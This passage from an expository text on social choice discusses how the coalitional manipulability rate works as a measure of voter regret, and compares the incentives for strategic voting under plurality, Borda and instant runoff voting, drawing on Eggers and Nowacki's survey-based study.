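De Panafieu and colleagues accept that large-scale coordination may be unrealistic. They therefore read the CM rate as a measure of voters' regret after the count, and credit this interpretation to Durand's 2015 thesis and a 2024 article by Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki. In the example, the 300 voters find out afterwards that they could have elected candidate 2, whom they all prefer to the winner, and they can regret this even if they never formed a coalition.

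This reply answers the objection, but it means that a high CM rate no longer predicts how people will vote, so the order of the rules does not show which one would suffer most from strategic voting in practice. The regret also belongs to the group, not to any single member. In the Borda example, candidate 1 leads candidate 2 by about 400 points when everyone is sincere, and one voter can reduce the lead by at most 3, so none of the 300 voters could have changed the result alone.

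The rate also counts every CM profile equally, whether a handful of voters could have changed the result or it would have taken nearly half the electorate, and regardless of how much those voters cared about the change. Voters may not notice the missed opportunity. After a plurality election, it is easy to see that supporters of a minor candidate could have changed the winner, but few people would see that a group could have done so under Borda by ranking the front-runner last.

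Eggers and Nowacki, in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, measured voters' incentives before the count, comparing plurality and IRV using 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. For each respondent, they calculated how much a strategic ballot would improve the expected result over a sincere one, given uncertain beliefs about how others would vote. They varied how precise these beliefs were and how many other voters were strategic.

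When voters' beliefs were fairly precise and strategic voting was not widespread, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times higher under plurality than under IRV. The gap grew when beliefs became less precise and more of the other voters were strategic. This supports IRV without assuming that voters coordinate.

But when beliefs were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, a larger share of voters could gain from a strategic ballot under IRV than under plurality, although each gained less. These gains tended to disappear when voters were less certain or others also voted strategically. This is compatible with IRV's low CM rates, because an individual's incentive depends on the small chance that one ballot decides the election, while the CM rate depends on what everyone who prefers another candidate could achieve together in the election that took place.
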